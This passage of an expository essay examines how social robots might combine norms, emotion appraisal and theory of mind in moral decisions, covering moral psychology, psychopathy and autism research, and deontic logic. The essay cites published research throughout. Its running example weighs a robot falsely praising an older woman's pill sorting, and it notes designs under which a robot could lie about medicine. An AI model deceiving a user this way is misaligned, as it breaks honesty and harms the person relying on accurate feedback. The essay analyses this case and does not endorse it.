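# Emotion appraisal and theory of mind in the moral decisions of social robots

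## What norms, emotion appraisal and theory of mind are, and how they might connect

Social robots interact with people in everyday settings such as care, teaching or play. Most of their moral decisions are small, such as whether to correct somebody, pass on what a patient said, or let a child win. Some researchers think a robot can handle these decisions by following rules. Others think rules are not enough, and want to connect the robot's reasoning to models of emotion and of what other people think and feel. This idea draws on moral psychology, the logic of obligation, and affective computing, the part of computer science that deals with emotion.

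A robot is helping an older woman practise sorting her pills into a weekly box. After a while, she drops a morning tablet into an evening compartment, sighs, and pushes the box away. If the robot tells her that one tablet is in the wrong place, she may give up the practice for good. If it tells her that she is doing well, she may carry on, but with a wrongly filled box and a mistaken idea of how well she sorts. The dilemma comes from *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, who designed a robot that chooses between false encouragement and an accurate assessment.

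### Norms, appraisal and theory of mind

Several norms apply to what the robot should say. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, something in a certain context, which enough people in a community both follow and demand that each other follow. The demand distinguishes a norm, such as queuing for coffee, from a common habit, such as taking milk in it. Norms also depend on context. When the researchers asked people which prescriptions held in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene.

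Deontic reasoning is reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Malle and colleagues write a norm as 𝔻(A, C), where A is an action, C is a context and 𝔻 is a deontic operator that marks the action as prescribed, permitted or prohibited. They let 𝔻 take any value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), because communities discourage some acts and forbid others. For illustration, lying to a learner about her medicine might have a value near 0, and encouraging a learner who is flagging might have a value of about 0.8. False encouragement would follow the weaker norm but break the stronger one, so with these values the robot should tell the truth. It should also look for something to say that follows both norms, such as that one tablet is in the wrong place and all the others are right. But the norm about encouragement applies only if she is flagging, and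 the robot cannot tell that from the pill box.

It depends on how she interprets the mistake. Scherer and Moors (2019) report broad agreement among emotion theorists that emotion mediates between changing events and a person's responses to them. In appraisal theories, a person evaluates an event against their goals and standards, and this evaluation, called appraisal, produces the emotion. The same event can therefore leave two people in quite different states. The woman may see the misplaced tablet as a sign that she can no longer live alone, and become discouraged. Her daughter, watching, may think only of the wrong dose and become frightened.

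Researchers break the evaluation into dimensions, or appraisal variables, such as how desirable the event is, how likely it is, who deserves blame for it and how much control anyone has. De Melo, Paiva and Gratch, in a handbook chapter on emotion in games, phrase these as questions such as "Does this help my goals?", "Who is responsible?" and "Can I cope?" The textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* sets out a longer list by the psychologist Klaus Scherer, which covers relevance, implications, coping potential and normative significance. Normative significance is whether the event fits one's own standards and those of one's society. Gratch and Marsella, in *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems*, suggest why an engineer would want emotion in a machine. According to appraisal theory, emotion marks events as threats or opportunities and recruits the mental, physical and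 social resources for dealing with them.

Changing a single appraisal variable can change a robot's emotional response to the same event. *Towards more humane machines* (Paiva, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that plays the Portuguese card game Sueca with a human partner and appraises the moves. If the program holds the robot responsible only for its own cards, a terrible move by the partner produces reproach and a great move produces admiration. The researchers then changed the program so that it also held the robot responsible for its partner's cards, and the same moves produced shame and pride.

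Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle, a psychologist, argues that a robot needs this ability together with a norm system, because people rely on both to predict one another. In the pill case, the robot has to infer the woman's state of mind from a sigh and a movement of the hands. She may have noticed her error and be in despair, or she may think the box is right and just be tired, and the kind thing to say is different in each case.

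The lie itself also involves theory of mind. Deceiving someone means trying to make her believe something one thinks is false, so a robot that does not represent her beliefs could utter false praise but could not classify it as deception. A simpler program that checked each sentence against the contents of the box would catch falsehoods but miss true sentences that mislead.

### Moral emotions

Some emotions are more closely tied to norms than others. Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, counts an emotion as moral if it has to do with the interests or welfare of society, or of someone other than the person who feels it. His two criteria, which both come in degrees, are that people can feel the emotion when they have no stake in the event, and that it disposes them to help others or uphold the social order. Anger at reading about an injustice to a stranger can meet both criteria to a high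 degree, but a violent rage born of sexual frustration meets neither. Haidt sorts the main moral emotions into four families.

| Family | Emotion | What typically sets it off | What people then tend to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-condemning | Contempt | Someone who does not measure up | Treat the person with less warmth and respect |
| | Anger | An unjustified wrong | Retaliate, or demand redress |
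| | Disgust | A breach of rules about the body, or degrading conduct | Avoid or expel the person |
| Self-conscious | Shame | A defect in oneself | Hide or withdraw |
| | Embarrassment | A slip in front of others | Withdraw a little, try to repair the impression |
| | Guilt | Harm one has done, above all to someone close | Confess, apologise, make amends |
| Other-suffering | Compassion | Another person's suffering or sorrow | Comfort and help |
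| Other-praising | Gratitude | A good turn that someone chose to do | Give thanks and return the favour |
| | Elevation | An act of great kindness or self-sacrifice | Try to become a better person |

The woman's frustration is not in the table. It concerns her own goal, since she wanted to finish the box and could not. If she takes the slip as proof that she is failing as a person, she feels shame, but if she worries that she has let her daughter down, her feeling is closer to guilt. The difference matters to a helper because shame makes people withdraw, while guilt makes them want to put things right.

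Haidt called his ranking of the emotions highly speculative, a Western researcher's best guess about his own culture, and noted that most Asian cultures have no separate words for shame and embarrassment. Later evidence supports some parts of his scheme better than others. The handbook chapter *Moral Emotions* (2025) reassesses his families of emotions by two criteria, whether moral events trigger the emotion and whether its consequences benefit the community. Anger, guilt and compassion meet both. Contempt and disgust do less well, and contempt may not be a distinct emotion. These doubts need not trouble roboticists much. Arkin brought Haidt's whole list into robotics in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, but the emotions he has modelled or hopes to model are guilt, compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse, none of which belongs to the condemning family, as contempt and disgust do.

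Empathy does not clearly belong in that group. Haidt does not count it as an emotion, because it is a tendency to feel whatever another person is feeling, including boredom. Paiva and colleagues adopt a definition of empathy as an emotional response that comes from understanding someone else's emotion and resembles that emotion to the extent that the observer has understood it correctly. Some other definitions require only the understanding. Under any of these definitions, the robot would have to represent the woman's discouragement before it could respond to it.

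### Four uses of emotion in a robot

The phrase "emotional robot" can cover four abilities, which Brey separates in *Should Robots be Equipped with Emotions?* A robot may recognise emotion, for example by classifying the sigh as frustration. It may reason about emotion, and work out that news of another error will probably make the frustration worse. It may have an emotion that affects its own reasoning, such as a state that rises after it has misled her and makes it less likely to mislead her again. And it may express emotion, with a softer voice or a drooping head. Brey thinks that recognising and reasoning about emotion are mostly beneficial, and that having and expressing it are more controversial.

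Reisenzein and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, take a robot "having" an emotion to mean that it has internal states whose causal roles in its program resemble those of emotions in people. They do not claim that existing machines feel anything. A robot's "guilt", in this sense, is a variable that plays a role similar to that of guilt in a person. The researchers add that a computational model of emotion can also help a program explain and predict the emotions of others, so the same software might serve both purposes.

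In practice, a robot can have some of the four abilities without the others. The robot in Chen and colleagues' design makes a happy gesture when it falsely praises the learner, but no modelled happiness produces the gesture. A robot could also have a guilt variable that affects its choices without ever showing guilt.

### Moral competence

Emotion and theory of mind are only part of what people look for in one another's moral conduct. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz set out five elements of moral competence. They base these on the capacities that ordinary people expect of each other, rather than trying to define true morality, and they assume that people will come to expect at least some of these capacities of robots.

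- A system of norms, in which concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers) serve broader principles and values, and the order of importance shifts with the context.
- A moral vocabulary, with words for norms, for violations, and for responses such as blaming, excusing and forgiving.
- Moral cognition and affect, which covers noticing that an event broke a norm, judging the person who caused it, and any emotion that goes with the judgment.
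- Moral decision making and action. This is harder than noticing: young children spot many violations and still struggle to build the norms into their own plans.
- Moral communication, which includes criticising others and explaining oneself. A robot that lied on purpose would owe the woman its reasons, and one that misread a label would owe her the cause of the error.

*Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) divides moral competence into four components, with vocabulary as part of the norm system. *Learning How to Behave* (Malle and Scheutz) has five components, grouped into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities.

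Malle and Scheutz include theory of mind under moral cognition rather than listing it separately, because blame depends on what a person meant to do. In their example, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about 75 percent of people judge this intentional. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt removes the remaining doubt, but if she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room, it looks like an accident. Affect is listed together with cognition, and researchers disagree about whether moral judgment needs affect at all.

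Malle and Scheutz distinguish moral competence from moral agency. Debates about agency tend to focus on consciousness, free will or a soul, and an engineer can do little with those. Competence has five elements, some of which come in degrees. A pill-sorting robot might be excellent at detecting errors, poor at deciding whether to mention them, and unable to explain its decision afterwards. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people will still treat such a machine as an agent, hold it to obligations and blame it, once they see in it a norm system and at least one of the other four elements. This is a conjecture about how people will react, and it leaves open whether they would be right.

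### Four possible connections

Norms can serve as standards for appraisal. Scherer's list includes a check on whether an event fits one's own standards and society's. If those standards include a norm against deceiving learners, a robot can appraise false praise as a breach of that norm as well as a way to keep the learner at the table, and a guilt variable can respond to the breach. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (human-robot interaction), describe a design that computes an emotion from several terms, including norm appraisals.

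A robot's appraisal can also depend on what it infers about people's minds. If the daughter had moved the tablet to make her mother look incapable, the robot would have grounds for modelled anger, but not if she had moved it by accident. The box looks the same in both cases, so the robot has to infer her intentions to tell them apart. Emotions can also be used to infer what someone is thinking. De Melo and colleagues mention a theory called reverse appraisal, on which observers interpret someone's emotion by working out how that person must have appraised the event. A look of shame would suggest that the woman has seen her mistake and blames herself for it.

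None of this changes what the robot does unless emotion also alters its decision, for example by making one option more likely or ruling one out. Arkin and colleagues go further and propose that moral emotions select the ethical theory that governs the choice. Such a robot might follow a duty of honesty while the woman is calm and weigh consequences once she is in distress. This is the riskiest of the four connections, because a robot that misreads a sigh could end up lying to her about medicine.

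Finally, norms can govern which emotion the robot shows. Malle and Scheutz imagine a robot that says coldly that a man deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting a child in the face. The judgment may be right and still upset a listener, since people expect concern or outrage to go with it, and failing to criticise with fitting intensity can itself break a norm. In the pill example, the risk is showing too much emotion. Alarm over a misplaced tablet might suit a conversation between two nurses but would badly discourage a learner who is close to giving up. A robot could meet such norms without modelling emotion, by using a table that pairs situations with expressions.

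## Whether moral conduct requires emotion and an understanding of other minds

People who say that a robot needs emotion to behave morally may mean any of three things, each with very different consequences for an engineer. They may mean that moral judgement consists partly in emotion, in which case a robot that feels nothing can only imitate it, however well somebody programs it. They may mean that emotion helps with practical decisions in ways that no set of rules can, such as by picking out what matters, in which case a modelled emotion might be enough. Or they may mean that people will not accept a robot without emotion, in which case a convincing display of it might be enough.

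The same writers often argue for theory of mind as well, but that argument has its own premises.

### Is moral judgement partly emotion?

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, asked whether artificial agents should count as moral agents, and looked at the moral significance of how they appear and perform. A year later he took up emotion. His argument runs roughly like this:

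1. Full moral agency depends on emotions.
2. Having emotions requires consciousness, mental states and feelings.
3. Current robots have none of these, and it is unclear how anyone could establish that a future robot had them.
4. So robots can at most follow rules.
5. An agent that follows rules without emotion is like a psychopath, and therefore dangerous.

Coeckelbergh still thought that future robots might learn to create the appearance of emotion, and with it the appearance of being fully moral. He called such robots "quasi-moral" and found them less troubling than they sound, because people also rely on appearances with each other. They cannot inspect another person's feelings before deciding to trust them. But if appearances are enough between people, it is hard to see why real feeling was a requirement. His conclusion fits better with the claim about what people will accept.

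The idea that morality depends on emotion goes back at least to David Hume. Kauppinen (2016), in *Empathy and Moral Judgment*, reconstructs his reasoning as follows. To approve or disapprove of something is to feel a distinctive pleasure or pain at the thought of it. When a person's own interests are not involved, she can feel this only by sharing the pleasure or pain of the people affected. So every moral judgement about others would involve empathy.

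Hardly anyone now defends such a strong view. People disapprove of tax evasion, although nobody can say exactly who suffers from it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggests that classifying an act as stealing, for example, is enough to produce disapproval, without any thought of the victim. He still describes this disapproval as a kind of anger, so his objection challenges the need for empathy in moral judgement but not the need for emotion.

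Michael Slote, another philosopher, argues that empathy is part of moral judgement itself. If a woman helps homeless people out of warmth, an observer who picks up her warmth will feel warmly towards her, and Slote holds that this feeling is moral approval. Kauppinen replies that a feeling picked up from someone else keeps its original target. Someone who picks up a friend's anger at Eilis becomes angry with Eilis, whereas Slote's account implies that he becomes angry with the friend. People also disapprove of some warm-hearted acts, such as throwing a cake at a politician out of pity for farm animals.

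Kauppinen is more sympathetic to the idea that empathy explains where moral rules come from. A child who sees several people cheated and shares their hurt may come to disapprove of cheating in general, without needing to empathise again each time. This version is much less of a problem for robots, because even if people needed empathy to arrive at the rule against cheating, an engineer can copy the rule. The difficulty would come when the copied rules give no answer or, as with the pill-sorting robot, conflict with each other. Kauppinen suggests that people with impaired empathy judge poorly in these situations, though he knew of no test of this.

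### What psychopathy shows

Psychopaths in the clinical sense are callous, manipulative, remorseless, impulsive and constantly in need of excitement. *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard, 2013) reviews evidence that they read other people well. In one study, 25 psychopaths did as well as 25 other people at inferring what characters in a story were thinking. But their bodies respond unusually weakly to signs of distress in a face or voice. Psychopaths and a comparison group both correctly identified moral violations in pictures, but the psychopaths did not show the activity in the brain's emotional circuits that the comparison group did.

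That result seems to count against the view that moral judgement is partly emotion. Defenders can reply that psychopaths only repeat what others have taught them and do not really judge the acts to be wrong. This reply is hard to test because it treats being moved by a wrong as part of judging it to be wrong.

Psychologists have therefore relied on a different measure, which is whether people distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones. Most people think hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but calling the teacher by her first name is wrong only if a rule forbids it. Children make this distinction from about age two or three. The psychologist R. J. R. Blair reported in 1995 that imprisoned psychopaths did not. They treated every violation as wrong whatever the authorities said, and Blair suspected that they could not tell the difference and were trying to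 make a good impression.

Later studies mostly suggest otherwise. Aharoni and colleagues (2012) told offenders to pick out 8 of 16 violations as wrong regardless of authority, so that nobody could gain by condemning them all. Offenders with high psychopathy scores did no worse overall, although the emotional part of the score, taken alone, did affect performance. *When sentimental rules collide* (Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman, 2011) adds that Blair later studied children with psychopathic tendencies, whose emotional responses to distress were severely impaired. These children still distinguished moral from conventional violations, and they mentioned harm about as often as other children when explaining the difference.

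Kauppinen considers the evidence from psychopaths inconclusive. They may also have trouble with reasoning and impulse control, and some philosophers trace their moral failings to those problems. But even if lack of emotion were the cause, it would not follow that a robot without emotion is dangerous in the same way. A psychopath has desires of his own and little to restrain them. A pill-sorting robot does not want money or excitement, and is more likely to do harm by applying a rule where it does not fit.

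### The reply from autism

Jeanette Kennett's *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) is the best-known reply to the idea that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. Bollard sets out the argument:

1. Psychopaths lack empathy and are amoral.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy.
3. Autistic people are not amoral.
4. So a lack of empathy cannot be what makes psychopaths amoral, and moral agency does not require empathy.

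Kennett thinks that moral agency requires "reverence for reason" rather than empathy. This is Immanuel Kant's idea of doing what the moral law requires because the law requires it. One of her examples is Jim Sinclair, an autistic man who was once with someone sobbing uncontrollably. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but he did not know what. He eventually worked out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett interprets Sinclair as acting from a concern to do the right thing, without empathy to guide him.

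Others have used similar material to reach the opposite conclusion. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), a blog post by an autistic author, describes and questions an argument from Deborah Barnbaum's book *The Ethics of Autism* that autistic people are not full moral agents because they have an empathy deficit and moral agency requires empathy. Barnbaum and Kennett disagree about whether agency requires empathy, but both assume that autistic people lack it.

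Bollard argues that this assumption is mostly false. She separates cognitive empathy (working out what another person thinks or feels) from affective empathy (responding to it emotionally). Autistic people tend to have difficulty with cognitive empathy. In one experiment, they were worse than others at inferring people's mental states from photographs, but once the researchers told them the right answer, their emotional reactions were as strong as anyone's. In another, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who noticed responded and offered comfort as often as other children. Psychopaths show the reverse pattern, with good cognitive empathy and very little affective empathy. Kauppinen mentions researchers who disagree about autism and think that difficulty in perceiving other minds also limits the emotional response.

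If Bollard is right, autism does not show that people can be moral without emotion. Sinclair may have acted from duty, but he may also have been moved by the other person's tears and wanted to help. Autism is also not a good comparison for the robots that engineers have in mind, because a robot with an accurate theory of mind and no feelings would be closer, in this one respect, to a psychopath.

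Kant's theory also gives feeling a larger place than Kennett's use of him suggests. Bollard points out that Kant thought people had an indirect duty to cultivate compassion, because it helps them see when they ought to act. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, argues that even Kant could not explain moral action without one feeling, respect for the moral law. But Kant was explaining how people do their duty despite inclinations that pull against it. A program has no such inclinations, so it may not need respect for the moral law in order to act morally.

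### Does emotion do work that rules cannot?

Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, make a more practical case, which does not depend on what moral judgement consists in. It has four steps:

1. Moral decisions often involve conflicting values, unpredictable results, and information that is incomplete or even false.
2. Programs that apply an explicit theory, such as utilitarianism or the Ten Commandments, struggle in these conditions. They would need to know a great deal about human psychology and the effects of actions, and to estimate whether they knew enough to decide.
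3. Programs that learn their values from experience are more flexible, but the technology of the time limited what they could learn.
4. So a moral machine will need both approaches together with some further faculties, which include emotional intelligence and theory of mind.

They say that agents that follow an ethical theory may need emotional intelligence, and that theory of mind is probably a prerequisite for full moral agency.

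To show how emotion could help, Wallach and colleagues describe LIDA, a model of human cognition that they had partly built as software. LIDA works in rapid cycles of sensing, attending and acting, each of which would take a person about 300 milliseconds. Within a cycle, parts of the current situation compete for attention. A feeling is an item in memory that is positive or negative and has a certain strength at each moment. Strong feelings help the part of the situation they belong to win attention. LIDA then broadcasts the winning part to the rest of the system, and the feelings in it make some actions more likely.

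Harder decisions take many cycles. One small process proposes an action, and others may object to it or support it. The proposal starts a timer, and if the timer runs out before another process objects, the action becomes a strong candidate. An objection stops the timer, which runs for slightly less time after each restart so that deliberation does not go on forever. In the pill-sorting case, the learner's distress might prompt a proposal to praise her, and the rule against deceiving her might then be raised as an objection.

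It is not clear that emotion is doing anything here that rules cannot. A feeling in LIDA is in effect a positive or negative number that directs attention and favours some actions. Chess programs also use numbers to decide which moves are worth examining, and nobody thinks they need emotions to play. The argument does support the claim that a robot needs some quick way of telling what matters. Wallach and colleagues add that nobody could know, without building and testing a complete LIDA, whether it would have the moral acumen that agency requires.

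Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, accepts that a robot needs something to narrow its options, since there are endless ways to describe a scene and endless things to do next. But he argues that artificial emotion is emotion in name only, because human emotions evolved with bodies, hormones and child-rearing, and a programmed variable has no such origin. He imagines a robot that watches children play and tells a running girl to stop because she might get hurt. Her mother would also see that the girl is enjoying herself and that running is good for her. A designer could make the robot value play as well as safety, but Moss thinks that such additions would never end, because a real playground involves too many conflicting concerns for a programmer to enter them all. This objection has less force against values that a machine learns from examples than against values written in by hand.

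### Evidence from moral dilemmas

If human moral judgement depends mostly on emotion, that is at least a reason to try emotion in machines. One of the most influential pieces of evidence for emotion's role is a 2001 brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, which used functional magnetic resonance imaging to track brain activity while people judged a series of dilemmas. *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (Christensen and Gomila, 2026) explains that each dilemma asked whether to do some harm in order to prevent a worse one, and that the harm was either personal or impersonal. In the trolley problem, most people accept killing one person to save five if the method is impersonal, such as pulling a switch, but they tend to refuse if they would have to push the person with their own hands.

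In this research, people took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, but there was no such difference for impersonal harms. The quick rejections coincided with more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in processing emotion. Greene explained the pattern with a dual-process theory, in which a fast, emotional process inclines people to reject the harm and a slower reasoning process weighs the consequences.

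A brain scan can show that emotion accompanies a moral judgement, but not that emotion causes it. A better test is to change what people feel and see whether their judgements change too. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined many experiments in which people felt disgust for an unrelated reason while they made moral judgements. According to the lecture notes *Does emotion influence moral judgment or merely motivate morally relevant action?*, the effect was at best quite small. The notes also mention a study in which people, in at least some cases, morally evaluated a situation before they felt disgust at it.

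These findings concern passing disgust, and guilt or compassion may work differently. Feelings about wrongs may also shape moral views slowly, over a lifetime. The lecture notes compare this to how people form beliefs about motion. Those beliefs come from years of watching things fall and roll, and briefly altering what people see would not change them much. Kauppinen makes a similar suggestion about cheating. If either is right, robots could adopt the moral views without having the feelings.

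Some findings challenge the dual-process theory. McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed Greene's data without some poorly designed dilemmas, and the difference between personal and impersonal harm disappeared. Christensen and Gomila then helped build a new set of dilemmas that also controlled for whether the harm was intended, whether it was avoidable, and whether the person doing it would benefit. Participants rated each action from 1 (I don't do it) to 7 (I do it). They answered equally quickly when they were strongly against or strongly for the action, and slowly only when their ratings fell in the middle of the scale. Whether the harm was personal made no difference. Christensen and Gomila conclude that a slow answer indicates inner conflict, not necessarily reasoning about consequences.

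Some evidence still supports the theory. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex mostly accept harm when the benefits are large enough, and they treat personal and impersonal cases alike. Emotion therefore seems to affect which judgement people make. But these patients still make moral judgements, which is hard to explain if moral judgement requires normal emotion.

Royzman and colleagues tested more directly whether people's strongest feeling determines their moral judgment. They wrote dilemmas in which one twin could save the other from death or paralysis only by breaking the taboo on incest, so that sympathy and disgust would lead to opposite answers. If moral rules get their force from feeling, people who are easily disgusted should have favoured the taboo, and sympathetic people should have favoured the rescue. In three studies, the strength of people's feelings did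 not predict their answers well, but their estimates of each option's negative consequences did.

Emotion may still be relevant. Christensen and Gomila found that the more upsetting a dilemma was, the more people refused to do the harm, and they regard emotion as a fast and often rational way of evaluating a situation. They reject a sharp division between emotion and reason. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, proposes distinguishing instead between two ways of assigning value. People may value an action in itself because of past experience, or they may use a model of cause and effect to predict its consequences. Both ideas come from reinforcement learning, a branch of computing in which programs learn from reward, so engineers already know how to build versions of both. A robot could learn to avoid false praise because it had turned out badly before, or it could predict that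 the learner would go home with a wrongly filled box.

### Judging without feeling

Malle and Scheutz deny that a robot needs affect to make moral judgements. Psychologists disagree about what affect does when a person notices a violation. It may mark the event as important, prompt a search for the cause, or bias the person towards blaming someone. Malle and Scheutz find no compelling evidence that the judgement requires affect, and they cite a brain-imaging study of criminal psychopaths to show that people can judge with little of it. They think a robot's lack of affect will matter little if it responds as people do to how severe a violation was, who caused it and whether it was intentional.

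Malle and Scheutz make a similar reply to LaChat, who argued that a moral robot must be able to feel the pain of others. A person can feel someone's pain and still act badly. They argue that people care instead about whether the agent makes decisions that minimise others' pain. If it does so by carefully considering the situation and the emotional states of the people in it, few would deny that it is acting morally.

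This is a good answer to the claim that emotion is necessary, but it depends on the large assumption that the robot can judge severity correctly, which includes knowing how much a remark will hurt a particular person. People can sometimes draw on their own feelings to judge this, whereas the robot would have to learn it from what others say and do. The robot also needs a theory of mind to consider people's emotional states at all.

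### Will people accept a robot without emotion?

The argument from acceptance has three steps. People will accept a robot as a moral partner only if it seems to care about what happens to them. They judge whether it cares mainly by the emotion it shows. So they will not accept a robot that shows none.

Malle and Scheutz agree with the opening premise but doubt the next one. They think people also judge caring by behaviour, such as paying attention, giving someone priority, and helping. If a robot's actions clearly show that it cares, they will count for more than whatever internal structure produces them. Malle and Scheutz make an exception for criticism, which can upset people if it sounds cold.

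Coeckelbergh hopes that the appearance of emotion will bring robots into moral life, but Moss expects that it won't convince people. He doubts that the mother or the child at the playground would believe that the robot was evaluating the situation emotionally, as they themselves were. Only studies of how people respond to such robots can settle this. Even if displays of emotion work, the separate objection that they deceive people remains.

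### Blame, excuse and other minds

The argument for theory of mind does not mention emotion:

1. How much blame a person deserves depends on what she intended, what she believed, and what she could have done differently.
2. Two acts can look the same from the outside and differ in all of these respects.
3. So an agent that is to blame and excuse people correctly has to represent their intentions and beliefs.

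Sometimes the harm is someone's state of mind. As Kauppinen points out, whether Emily is to blame for hurting Joe's feelings depends partly on whether his feelings were hurt, and a robot that represents only what Emily said cannot determine that.

Several studies have found that autistic participants tend to judge accidental harms to be as bad as deliberate ones. Kauppinen finds this unsurprising, since they have difficulty taking the perspective of the person who did the harm. These findings are averages, and so a poor guide to any individual's judgment. But if Bollard is right that affective empathy is largely intact in autism, they suggest that feeling for the victim of a harm does not make up for not knowing what the person who caused it intended.

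People can understand others without sharing their feelings, so the need to understand other minds does not make emotion necessary. Psychopaths, for example, read people well but feel little for them. The autistic scientist Temple Grandin has described a different method. Over the years she built up a mental library of how people behaved in different circumstances, and she replays these memories like videotapes to predict what someone will do. Grandin does have feelings for others, but her method does not rely on those feelings.

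So the argument that moral conduct requires theory of mind holds even if the argument for emotion fails, at least for judging blame and excuse. But a robot can notice that someone has broken a norm without knowing why they did it, and it can obey a rule against entering a bedroom at night without knowing what the person inside is thinking. Helping someone usually requires more understanding of their state of mind. Bollard quotes the philosopher Barbara Herman, who observes that people who do not see that someone is in pain will not be much help, however good their principles.

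Theory of mind is not enough for good conduct. Psychopaths use their understanding of other people to manipulate them. A robot that can work out which remark would hurt someone still needs a reason not to make it, such as a norm, a goal or a modelled emotion.

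## How a robot reasons about norms

A robot that must choose between honesty and encouragement needs a way to work out what its norms require. Deontic logic is the formal study of this kind of reasoning. In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken trace it as an academic discipline to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Roboticists have adopted deontic logic's operators and encountered its long-standing difficulty with conflicting duties.

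### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic puts an operator in front of a statement p. Op means that p is obligatory, Pp that it is permitted, and Fp that it is forbidden. Only one operator has to be basic, because it defines the other two:

- Pp = ¬O¬p. An act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it.
- Fp = O¬p. An act is forbidden if there is an obligation to refrain from it.

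An act is optional if neither doing it nor refraining from it is obligatory. The pattern is modeled on the logic of necessity, where something is possible if its opposite is not necessary. But whatever is necessary is also true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* notes, while people and robots often fail to do what they should.

In the pill-sorting example, let t mean that the robot tells the truth about the box, and let k mean that it keeps the woman in training. Suppose that only a false remark would keep her there.

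1. Ot. The robot ought to tell the truth.
2. Ok. It ought to keep her in training.
3. k → ¬t. In every course of action open to the robot, keeping her in training means not telling the truth.
4. O¬t. This follows from 2 and 3, because whatever an obligatory act requires is obligatory too.
5. Ot ∧ O¬t. The robot ought to tell the truth and ought not to.

Line 5 is a contradiction in standard deontic logic, the textbook system. This system treats an act as obligatory if it happens in every ideal situation, and assumes that there is at least one such situation. No situation contains both t and ¬t, so they cannot both be obligatory. The system therefore includes an axiom called D, ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), which rules out explicit moral dilemmas, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. From line 5, the robot could prove even that it ought to throw the pill box out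 of the window, because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. If the woman would carry on after a tactful correction, the two duties are compatible. But whether she would is a fact about her that logic alone can't establish.

### Priorities, exceptions and duties after a breach

Where the conflict is real, the usual repair is to make duties defeasible, so that each holds unless a stronger one defeats it. Defeasible deontic logic writes such rules with a double arrow and ranks them:

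- r1: speaking ⇒ O(truthful)
- r2: learner flagging ⇒ O(keep in training)
- r1 > r2

Both rules apply unless they clash, in which case r1 takes precedence and the robot draws no conclusion from r2. The robot avoids the contradiction only because someone wrote the third line.

A program can work out some of these rankings for itself. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives an example in which Karli tells an assistant not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The permission is later and narrower than the ban, so it becomes an exception. If she then banned all sharing again, the new ban would cancel the exception. A narrow ban also limits a broad permission, whichever came first. The paper proves that these rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible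 in the same context.

Suppose the woman with the pill box had told the robot to encourage her and never to tell her anything false. Since neither instruction is a special case of the other, the ban would take priority under these rules, and the robot could not praise her falsely however discouraged she was. That is cautious, and the robot would not weigh how either choice would affect her. The system also treats an obligation only as permission to act once the robot has made a plan, so the instruction would never prompt the robot to encourage her.

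Priorities do not cover what the robot should do after it breaks a norm. Van der Torre and Tan define contrary-to-duty obligations as those that apply only once somebody has violated another obligation. Standard deontic logic handles these badly as well. Suppose the robot has praised the woman falsely. It ought to tell the truth (Ot), and it ought to be the case that if it tells the truth, it does not apologise (O(t → ¬a)). Together these imply that it ought not to apologise (O¬a). But if it does not tell the truth, it ought to apologise (¬t → Oa), and it did not tell the truth (¬t), so it ought to apologise (Oa). The four statements are reasonable, but they lead to another contradiction. Defeasible deontic logic has a connective, ⊗, for these cases. The rule "truthful ⊗ correct yourself" means that the robot should tell the truth and, if it has not, should correct itself.

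Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, used this logic to control a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell was off-limits unless a sign turned green, and if the cube ended up there while it was off-limits, the arm had a duty to push it out. The arm kept the cube out of forbidden areas in 64.7% of 400 runs, 5.9 times as often as an arm that ignored the rules. When the researchers gave it the cube's true position, the figure rose to 93%, so most of the failures came from perception. The duty to push the cube out was triggered 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre cell. A social robot with the same weakness might also act on duties it does not have, for example by apologising for a lie it never told.

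Measured compliance also depended on the wording of the ban. Waldner and colleagues counted a violation if any part of the cube crossed the centre cell. When they rescored that rule by the position of the cube's centre, compliance rose from about 65% to 95%. A norm against deceiving a learner is at least as open to interpretation, since it may or may not cover statements that are true but misleading.

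### How norms enter a robot's decisions

DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection, Cognition) is a robot architecture, a set of connected programs for seeing, understanding speech, planning and acting. Scheutz and others have used it for many years to study how a robot can follow norms. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes what happens when someone in a kitchen asks a DIARC robot for something to cut a tomato with.

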